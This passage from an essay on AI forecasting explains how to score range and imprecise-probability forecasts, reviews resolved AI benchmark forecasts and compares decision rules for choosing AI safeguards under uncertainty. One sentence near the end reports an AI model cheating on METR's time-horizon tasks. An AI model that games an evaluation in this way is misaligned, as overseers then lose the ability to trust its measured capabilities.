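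The method still needs assumptions that a range avoids. The fitted distributions must have roughly the right shape, the network must include the dependencies that matter, and the experts' intervals must reflect how much they know. The last assumption looks doubtful. Murray and colleagues found that the experts varied greatly in how confidently they assessed their own uncertainty. The language models gave narrower intervals than the human experts, especially for more capable AI, where there is less evidence. If those intervals are too narrow, the simulated results will be too, and running more simulations won't correct them.

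The simulation can compare scenarios and show which factors add most to the risk. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time already increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, but do not yet recommend using the exact figures for decisions.

One method combines the experts' results in a mixture, which amounts to picking an expert at random for each simulation run. If one expert expected $1 million of damage a year and another expected $100 million, an equal mixture would give an expected value of about $50 million, which neither expert believes. A p-box drawn around both experts' distributions would give a range of $1 million to $100 million for the expected damage. That describes the disagreement better, but a regulator with a $20 million limit could not use it to determine whether the risk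 was too high.

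## Checking range forecasts against outcomes

A forecast as wide as $1 million to $100 million is hard to prove wrong. Forecasters who use probabilities have well-tested ways to check their forecasts against outcomes. Most of these methods fail for ranges, and the fixes so far require someone to decide how heavily to penalize a wide range.

### How outcomes test a probability

Refuting a forecast of 20% takes many outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events they gave a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use.

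Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 10 out of 20 events happen. Someone who said 50% every time is calibrated. So is someone who said 90% for ten of the events, nine of which happened, and 10% for the other ten, one of which happened. The Brier score tells them apart. For a forecast p, it is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always said 50% averages 0.25, and the other averages 0.09.

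The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 \;=\; q(1-q)+(p-q)^2 .$$

The reported probability p affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance that the time horizon will pass 256 hours expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so, 0.17 for saying 10% and 0.20 for saying 40%. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) calls a rule "strictly proper" if stating one's true probability minimises the expected penalty. Using the plain distance between p and y as the penalty would not be strictly proper, because the same forecaster would expect 0.32 for saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying 0%.

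The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. The same work, which tested probabilities for a medical expert system, points out that forecasts for a disease can score badly just because it lacks clear-cut symptoms and many of the honest probabilities are near 50%. Forecasters should therefore be compared on the same questions.

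### Why ranges resist the test

Forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability can also be checked for calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls such forecasts calibrated if the number of events that happened lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper probabilities. A forecaster who gives "10% to 40%" for each of ten events passes if between one and four of them happen. A forecaster who gives "0 to 100%" for every event passes regardless of the outcomes.

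Ranges for a quantity have the same weakness. A forecast that the time horizon will be above zero is never wrong, and a forecast of 16 to 1,024 hours counts as equally wrong whether the horizon turns out to be 1,025 hours or 100,000.

If nine in ten ranges in a forecaster's long record have contained the answer, readers can treat the next one as a 90% interval, provided the questions are similar. That is a probability based on frequencies, though, and a forecaster can raise the hit rate just by widening every range. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports a single miss among the 90% intervals from a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts. The miss was the video game Angry Birds, at which the experts had expected AI to beat humans by the time the article appeared. One miss is about right for ten intervals, but one in fifty would suggest that the experts had made their intervals too wide.

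### The interval score

A score for intervals therefore has to count width as well as misses. The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out such a score in 2007, building on work from around 1970. For an interval from l to u that should contain the answer x with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(x-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{x>u\}.$$

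The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so an interval that contains the answer costs only its width. (Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work does the opposite.)

To see why the score is proper, suppose a forecaster raises the upper end by a small step. This always adds the length of the step to the width, but if the answer lies above the interval, it also reduces the penalty by 2/α times that length. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an answer above it exceeds α/2. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the forecaster should stop when a 5% chance remains above the interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

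Hit rate and average width are not enough to judge range forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for making a 95% interval, and each method's intervals contained the answer about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79 and a penalty of 10.64, while another had an average width of 4.00 and a penalty of 9.55. The narrowest method did worse because its intervals shrank to a point exactly when the process was hardest to predict.

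A forecaster who gives a bare range claims that the answer is certain to fall inside it, which corresponds to an α of zero. The next table gives the penalty, in doublings, for the range of 16 to 1,024 hours if the horizon turns out to be 2,048 hours, one doubling above the top of the range.

| Claimed coverage | α | Penalty for 16–1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 26 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 206 |
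| 99.9% | 0.001 | 2,006 |
| 100% | approaching 0 | no limit |

A range of 16 to 4,096 hours would have received a penalty of 8 on every row. As α approaches zero, widening a range reduces its expected penalty as long as a miss is still possible. For a quantity with no maximum, such as a time horizon, only an infinite upper end rules out a miss above the range. A forecaster who wants a finite penalty therefore has to accept some rate of misses, which makes the range a probability interval.

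### No strictly proper score for imprecise probabilities

Forecasts with a lower and an upper probability seem easier to score, because they already contain probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, looked for a version of the Brier score for them. Their result, which appeared in full in 2012, is that no scoring rule can meet all of these conditions:

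- The penalty for each forecast and outcome is a single real number.
- The penalty changes continuously as the two bounds change.
- The rule is strictly proper, so a forecaster does best by reporting their actual bounds and does worse with any others.

No continuous scoring rule can give every forecaster a reason to report their true interval. A forecast about a yes-or-no event has two possible penalties, one if the event happens and one if it does not, so we can plot it as a point on a plane. Under the Brier score, single probabilities form a curve, and moving along it lowers one penalty only by raising the other. An interval has two bounds that can vary separately, so under a continuous rule the points for all the intervals must fill an area, unless some different intervals share a point. If they fill an area, some forecasts have others below and to the left of them, with a lower penalty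 whatever happens. If two intervals share a point, a forecaster has no reason to report the true one rather than the other.

Both failures are easy to produce. The medical study converted each imprecise assessment to a single probability and calculated its Brier score. If we use midpoints for this, "10% to 40%" and "20% to 30%" both become 25% and always get the same score. Adding a penalty for width, such as a tenth of the distance between the bounds, separates them. But then "10% to 40%" scores 0.593 if the event happens and 0.093 if it does not, while a plain "25%" scores 0.563 and 0.063. Lower scores are better, so every forecaster would get a better score by hiding their imprecision and reporting only the midpoint.

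The theorem also matters in philosophy. Jim Joyce has argued that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and also that a set of probabilities can represent a belief better than a single probability can. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the two positions are incompatible.

The theorem does not apply to bare ranges on yes-or-no questions, because they allow only three answers: yes, no and maybe. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct yes or no, 1 for a wrong one, and 0.25 for "maybe" whatever the outcome. A forecaster who wants the lowest worst-case penalty will then answer honestly, whether sure of yes, sure of no or unsure. But somebody has to choose the penalty for "maybe", and if it were zero, forecasters would never need to give any other answer.

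### Scores with a decision or a price built in

One reply is to accept the theorem and give up on a score that suits everyone. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), the philosopher Jason Konek regards the impossibility as inherent in imprecision. He has proposed a family of scores, based on the Hurwicz criterion, that mix the best and worst cases in proportions the user chooses.

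Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) score a forecast by the loss to someone who uses it to make a decision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10–40% chance that the horizon will pass 256 hours. A cautious company that loses money if the horizon passes 256 hours will act as if the chance were 40%, while a cautious company that loses money if it doesn't will act as if the chance were 10%. Publishing both bounds is useful when the forecaster doesn't know which company will use the forecast; if the forecaster does know, a single number is just as useful. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* reports that good calibration and a good score can conflict for imprecise forecasts, whereas they align for single probabilities.

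Another reply puts an explicit price on imprecision. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, compare classifiers, some of which produce a single distribution and some a credal set. Their penalty is

$$\mathcal{E} = d(y,\hat y)+\lambda\, NS[m].$$

The distance d is the logarithmic score of the distribution in the credal set that gives the true category the highest probability. NS is Dubois and Prade's non-specificity, here with natural logarithms. The user sets λ, which determines how heavily imprecision is penalized. Manchingal and colleagues suggest a low λ if the system may decline to answer, as when it identifies diseased crops in drone photographs, and a high λ if it has to act, as in a self-driving car.

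They tested the penalty on three standard sets of images. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. (The column for λ = 0.1 follows from the two components.)

| Classifier | Accuracy | Distance | Non-specificity | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, as a credal set | 93.8% | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Random-set network | 93.0% | 0.398 | 0.009 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
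| Evidential deep learning | 59.1% | 0.002 | 2.267 | 0.23 | 2.27 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged | 93.8% | 0.195 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Evidential deep learning had the smallest distance but the worst accuracy. Its credal sets were so large that they nearly always contained a distribution close to the truth, and its non-specificity was close to the maximum of 2.30. It still ranked above the random-set network when λ was 0.1, even though the random-set network classified far more images correctly. When λ was 1, the random-set network narrowly ranked first among the six classifiers that produce sets.

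With λ at 1, the best single-distribution classifier had a lower penalty than every set-valued one on all three image collections. On CIFAR-10, keeping the ensemble's predictions as a set gives a lower penalty than averaging them only if λ is below about 0.43. Manchingal and colleagues left single-distribution classifiers out of their rankings to make the effect of λ clearer.

The same formula can score a bare range. If a range has n bands and contains the answer, the distance is zero and the penalty is λ ln n. When λ is 1, a uniform distribution over the same bands gets the same penalty. When λ is below 1, the range scores better than the uniform distribution, and when λ is 0, no forecast scores better than a range that covers everything. If the answer falls outside the range, the penalty is infinite, as with the interval score.

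### AI forecasts that have resolved

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but many shorter-term questions about AI already have answers. In 2019, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

A more recent set of forecasts comes from a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025, run by the website AI Digest. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. Three of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomous behaviour. All three ratings went up. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49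 and 0.12, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three questions about one company's ratings are too few to show poor calibration.

The respondents did better on benchmarks. Four of these have scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 |
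| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 20 |

Suppose one forecaster had published ranges of 10 points either side of these medians and another had used 20 points. The narrower ranges would have contained two of the four answers, and the wider ones all four. Which forecaster did better depends on α. Under the interval score for 90% intervals, the average penalty is 83 for the narrower ranges and 40 for the wider ones. For 50% intervals, the penalties are 33 and 40, so the narrower ranges do better. This comparison can't be settled if the forecasters don't state a coverage level.

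### A median without an interval

LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming, and nearly every model failed its hard problems in 2025. In a survey that ended in December that year, the median expert predicted that the best score on those problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

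The problem set changes over time, so later scores could be lower, although the institute says that the question will resolve at 33% or more. The set was also small. A reader commented that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four leading models had previously solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' 14% forecast therefore corresponds to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

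How bad this miss was depends on how much probability the experts had given to high scores. The institute's summary gives no interval for 2026. For 2030, it reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%, but this shows only how much the forecasters disagreed with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts on the same panel's earlier questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A range based only on the experts' central forecasts would leave out each expert's own uncertainty.

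### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In an older case, forecasters did publish full distributions. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Professional forecasters competing for prizes on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that this was in the far tail of their distribution. The result on MMLU was also in the far tail, with the best model reaching 68% against a forecast of 57.1%. The forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, and progress on one of them was slower than expected.

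Suppose two other forecasters in 2021 had given ranges for MATH of 5–30% and 5–45%. Both ranges would have missed the result, and without a score nobody could say more than that. The interval score for 90% intervals gives them penalties of 431 and 146. If the forecasters had instead given distributions, with chances of 2% and 0.1% for a result above 50%, that result would have been 20 times as probable under one forecast as under the other. A Bayesian who had trusted both forecasters equally should then trust the better one 20 times as much as the other.

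A range forecast shows only whether the answer fell inside, below or above the range, while a full distribution also shows the percentile at which it fell. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that, in Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster near the top, the forecaster expects too little progress, and if they cluster at both ends, the distributions are too narrow.

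Published percentiles can reveal a bad forecast early. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters initially put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, but the record had reached 69.6% by June 2023. AI experts in the same tournament had a median of 80% for 2024 and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. In 2023, Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, rather than the 5% that a 95th percentile implies, and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. By that measure, the experts' median was right but their upper tail was too thin, which they could correct without moving the median.

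Readers can also check the assumptions behind a missed range, if the forecaster stated them. The jump to 50.3% came from Minerva, which its developers had trained further on a large amount of mathematical text. If a forecaster had given a range of 5–30% "unless somebody trains a large model specially for mathematics", readers could have seen that this exception had occurred. For his 2023 distributions, Steinhardt had published the sources of improvement he expected. He later found that he had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

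One outcome is weak evidence about either kind of forecast. Minerva's score came out on the day the 2022 question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the answer would have been about 7%, the range of 5–30% would have been right, and the forecasters' median would have been too high.

The tails of a published distribution may not reflect what the forecaster believed. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result without this limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

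## Making decisions from a range

A forecast that is hard to score can still guide a decision, because some choices are best at most or all of the values in a range. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing without probabilities. Besides the range of capabilities, each rule requires an estimate of how bad each option's outcome would be at each possible value, and most require other inputs too.

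Suppose a company has to choose safeguards for an AI model before it knows whether the model's capability is low or high. Decision theorists call these two possibilities states. In this invented example, strong safeguards cost $4 million in either state. Light safeguards cost $1 million if capability is low and $10 million if it is high, because the higher figure includes damage from misuse.

### Four rules without probabilities

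One option dominates another if it never costs more and costs less in at least one state. Strong safeguards would dominate a plan that costs 5 if capability is low and 10 if it is high, so the company could drop that plan. To check for dominance, the company only needs to know how the options' costs rank in each state. This reasoning assumes that the choice of safeguards does not affect which state occurs. Neither strong nor light safeguards dominates the other, because each is cheaper in one state.

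Minimax loss, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the option with the smallest worst-case cost. The worst-case costs are 4 for strong safeguards and 10 for light ones, so the rule picks strong safeguards. The company has to be able to rank costs across states, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the choice. It would be the same if light safeguards cost 5 or 10,000 when capability is high.

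Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage, does use the size of the gap between options. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the state that occurs. Strong safeguards have a regret of 3 if capability is low and 0 if it is high, while light safeguards have a regret of 0 if capability is low and 6 if it is high. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it also favours strong safeguards. It requires a complete list of options, because a missing option might have been the best one in some state.

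The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the best and worst cases:

$$w \times \text{lowest cost} + (1-w) \times \text{highest cost}.$$

Strong safeguards score 4 whatever the weight w, and light ones score 10 − 9w, so the rule favours strong safeguards if w is below 2/3. The weight measures the company's optimism rather than anything about AI. Two companies with the same range and costs can therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

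### When one comparison is enough

If the probability of high capability is p, light safeguards have an expected cost of 1 + 9p, which is more than 4 when p is above 1/3. As with the earlier 10% threshold, a company that decides by expected cost needs to know only whether p is above 1/3, not a full distribution.

A vague forecast is sometimes enough to answer that question. In the probability box from the projection section, the chance of a time horizon over 512 hours is between nearly 0% and 25%. If "high" means over 512 hours, light safeguards have the lower expected cost under every distribution in the box. If it means over 32 hours, the chance is at least 96%, and strong safeguards have the lower expected cost. If it means over 256 hours, the chance is between 0.4% and 78%, so the company has to find more evidence or use another rule.

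### How the edge of a range can decide

Suppose the range also includes an extreme state in which neither set of safeguards prevents most of the damage. The loss in that state is 16 with strong safeguards and 15 with light ones.

| | Low | High | Extreme | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of strong safeguards | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Cost of light safeguards | 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Regret of strong safeguards | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
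| Regret of light safeguards | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Minimax loss now favours light safeguards because their loss in the extreme state is 15, compared with 16 for strong safeguards, even though strong safeguards do better by 6 in the high state. Hurwicz's rule favours light safeguards at every weight because they have both the lowest best-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss. Minimax regret still favours strong safeguards.

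A decision based on minimax loss depends on whether the range includes the extreme state, and the ends of a range are often its least certain part. For example, a company that applied minimax loss to the one-year projection might base its whole plan on the extreme case of 944 hours.

Severe outcomes do deserve a lot of influence. A company may survive many small losses but not one large one, and some harms from AI could be irreversible or fall on people who never accepted the risk. Sarma and colleagues argue similarly that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that catches a government unprepared would do far more harm than building evaluation facilities too early. But this argument only supports preparing for severe outcomes that preparation can change. In the example, the company can hardly reduce the damage in the extreme state,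 yet using minimax loss means giving up protection in the high state because of that damage.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option the company would not choose can change its choice between the others. Suppose the company could also pause deployment, at a cost of 9 in every state. A pause would be the best option in the extreme state, which raises the largest regret of strong safeguards to 7. The largest regret of light safeguards stays at 6, and that of the pause is 8, so the rule now selects light safeguards over strong ones. A defender of the rule can say that regret compares a choice with its alternatives, so the alternatives ought to matter. Still, a company that uses the rule should check whether its choice depends on an option it never seriously considered.

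### Measuring uncertainty by what it costs

In *Relatively Robust Decisions* (2023), Thomas Weber calls the usual focus on worst cases "tunnel vision" that leads to cautious strategies and missed opportunities. He instead looks for an option whose payoff in every state is a good fraction of the best payoff available in that state.

To apply this to the safeguards, suppose the model earns 20 before costs. Strong safeguards leave payoffs of 16, 16 and 4, and light ones leave 19, 10 and 5. Strong safeguards always achieve at least 80% of the best payoff, while light ones achieve only 62.5% in the high state. If the model earns only 17, strong safeguards guarantee 50% of the best payoff and light ones guarantee 54%, so the choice reverses. This happens because subtracting 3 from every payoff changes the fractions, even though it leaves all the regrets unchanged.

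*A Measure of Decision-Based Payoff Uncertainty* (Weber, 2025) uses the same comparison to measure uncertainty. It divides each past decision's shortfall from the best possible payoff by that best payoff, then averages the results. The measure is 0 if every decision was the best one in hindsight and 1 if the decisions earned nothing although a positive payoff was available. If the company used strong safeguards for four models that each earned 20 before costs, and two proved low in capability, one high and one extreme, the shortfalls would be 16%, 16%, 0 and 20%. The measure would then be 0.13, compared with 0.09 if the company had used light safeguards.

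EPFL's *A New Measure for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2025) emphasises that the measure uses only realised payoffs and needs no beliefs or probability models. But it needs a record of outcomes, and someone has to work out what the best alternative would have earned. A company facing its first decision about a new kind of AI has no such record. Anyone using the average to guide the next decision also has to assume that the next case resembles the past ones, much as one does with frequencies. The measure is always 0 for someone with only one option, however little they know. It therefore measures how much payoff is lost by not knowing, unlike Hartley entropy, which measures how many possibilities remain.

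### Info-gap: how wrong an estimate can be

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap method starts from a best estimate and asks how far it can be wrong before a plan fails. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the method grew out of his work on mechanical reliability. A plan d has to meet some requirement, such as a limit on cost. With $\tilde u$ as the estimate and $U(\alpha,\tilde u)$ as all the values within a distance α of it, the plan's robustness is

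$$\hat\alpha(d)=\max\{\alpha\ge 0 : d \text{ meets the requirement for every } u\in U(\alpha,\tilde u)\}.$$

The company prefers the plan with the greatest robustness. A stricter requirement lowers the robustness, and if the company requires exactly the outcome the estimate predicts, the robustness is zero. Ben-Haim also defines "opportuneness", the smallest error in the estimate that would make a better-than-expected outcome possible.

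Suppose a company estimates next year's time horizon at 64 hours. Light safeguards meet its requirement for any horizon up to 256 hours. Strong safeguards meet it for any horizon of 32 hours or more, because below that they cost more than they are worth. The light plan tolerates an error of two doublings and the strong plan only one halving, so info-gap favours the light plan.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), Ben-Haim says the method does not require knowing the worst case. This is an advantage for time horizons, which have no maximum. Moshe Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, replies that the method tests only values near the estimate. If uncertainty is as severe as Ben-Haim assumes, there is no reason to expect the true value to be among them, and a plan that is robust near the estimate may be fragile elsewhere. In the example, if the full range is 16 to 1,024 hours,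 the light plan fails over two of the six doublings and the strong plan over only one. Moving the estimate from 64 to 128 hours also reverses the ranking, because the strong plan then tolerates two doublings and the light plan one.

Sniedovich, who has campaigned against info-gap since 2006, also says its robustness is the same as the "radius of stability", which engineers have long used to study small disturbances. He classes its models as worst-case models of Wald's type, which Ben-Haim disputes. Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics, because the formula above requires the plan to work at the worst point within a distance α, although the method doesn't look for the worst point in the whole range.

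His objection to using the method under severe uncertainty is even stronger, because a forecaster who can defend only a range may have no best estimate to start from. When the forecaster has a well-supported estimate, info-gap is still useful for checking how much error a plan can tolerate.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed a method that tests plans across the whole range. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe robust decision making as running the usual analysis backwards:

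1. The people involved agree on goals, options and uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how a proposed plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails.
4. The decision-makers compare trade-offs, revise the plan and test it again.

The analysts ask what somebody would have to believe to prefer one plan over another, rather than which future is most likely. The 1/3 threshold for safeguards is an answer to this kind of question.

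RAND used the method for a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan did not account for climate change. The plan missed its cost goal in 120 of 200 cases. Costs were high when three conditions occurred together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching the groundwater, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than expected. The number of high-cost cases fell to about 30 under a version that kept the same first steps but had the agency check supply and demand every five years and correct the plan if the gap grew too large. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and water storage, which reduced the number to 25.

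RAND also analyzed whether federal terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money. Two government agencies had concluded that it would not, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied the share of those owners' losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other factors. It found that the insurance saved money under a wide range of assumptions, so it did not need to predict what Congress would do.

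These are RAND's own accounts of its successes. Also, 120 failures in 200 cases do not amount to a 60% chance of failure, because the number depends on which cases the analysts include. Choosing the plan with the fewest failures treats all cases as equally important, which brings back a form of the principle of indifference. This problem disappears if a new plan fails only in cases where the old one also fails, since the new plan is then at least as good in every case.

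### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that planners use AGI forecasts to construct scenarios, rather than optimise around them as point estimates. Defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Some investments are worthwhile in every AGI scenario, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on particular timelines, and planners should state which timeline they assume.

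Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revisit the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Planners should base security measures on demonstrated capabilities. They can base help for workers on observed job losses, though governments need years to set up the programmes. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

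The triggers should not set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and people dispute what a milestone means once it is reached. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how such a dispute could arise. If "several weeks" meant a time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, Sol would have been far below the trigger if cheating counted as failure and far above it if cheating counted as success.

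Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look for a policy that does not depend on a forecast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can.

### The cost of ignoring likelihood

Bayesians object that rules without probabilities waste effort on remote cases. Suppose low and high capability are about equally likely, and the extreme state has a one in a million chance. The expected cost is then about 4 with strong safeguards and about 5.5 with light ones. Minimax loss still selects the light ones, so the company accepts an expected cost 1.5 higher to save 1 in a case that will almost certainly never occur. Sarma and colleagues see the same danger in policy, where appeals to catastrophic risks can justify almost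 any amount of spending and divert money from present problems.

The company could avoid this by removing the extreme state from the range, but it would then be judging the state too unlikely to matter without saying how likely it thinks the state is.

Likelihood helps only if someone can defend the figure, and remote cases have the least evidence. Sometimes a rough figure is enough. For example, raising the chance of the extreme state from zero to 10% lowers the threshold for high capability only from 33% to 31%. But suppose strong safeguards cost 3 more than light ones in ordinary states and save 3,000 in the extreme one. Strong safeguards then have the lower expected cost if the chance of the extreme state is above about 0.1%, and nobody can use the record of past AI models to tell a chance of 0.01% from one of 1%. Giving a precise probability in this case would hide that the decision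 rests on a guess.

A company without that probability still has to decide how much protection to buy. Minimax regret would favour the strong safeguards at any extra cost below 3,000, however unlikely the extreme state is. At an extra cost of 2,000, minimising expected cost would favour them only if the chance of the extreme state were above 40%, and the company may well be able to defend the claim that it is lower.
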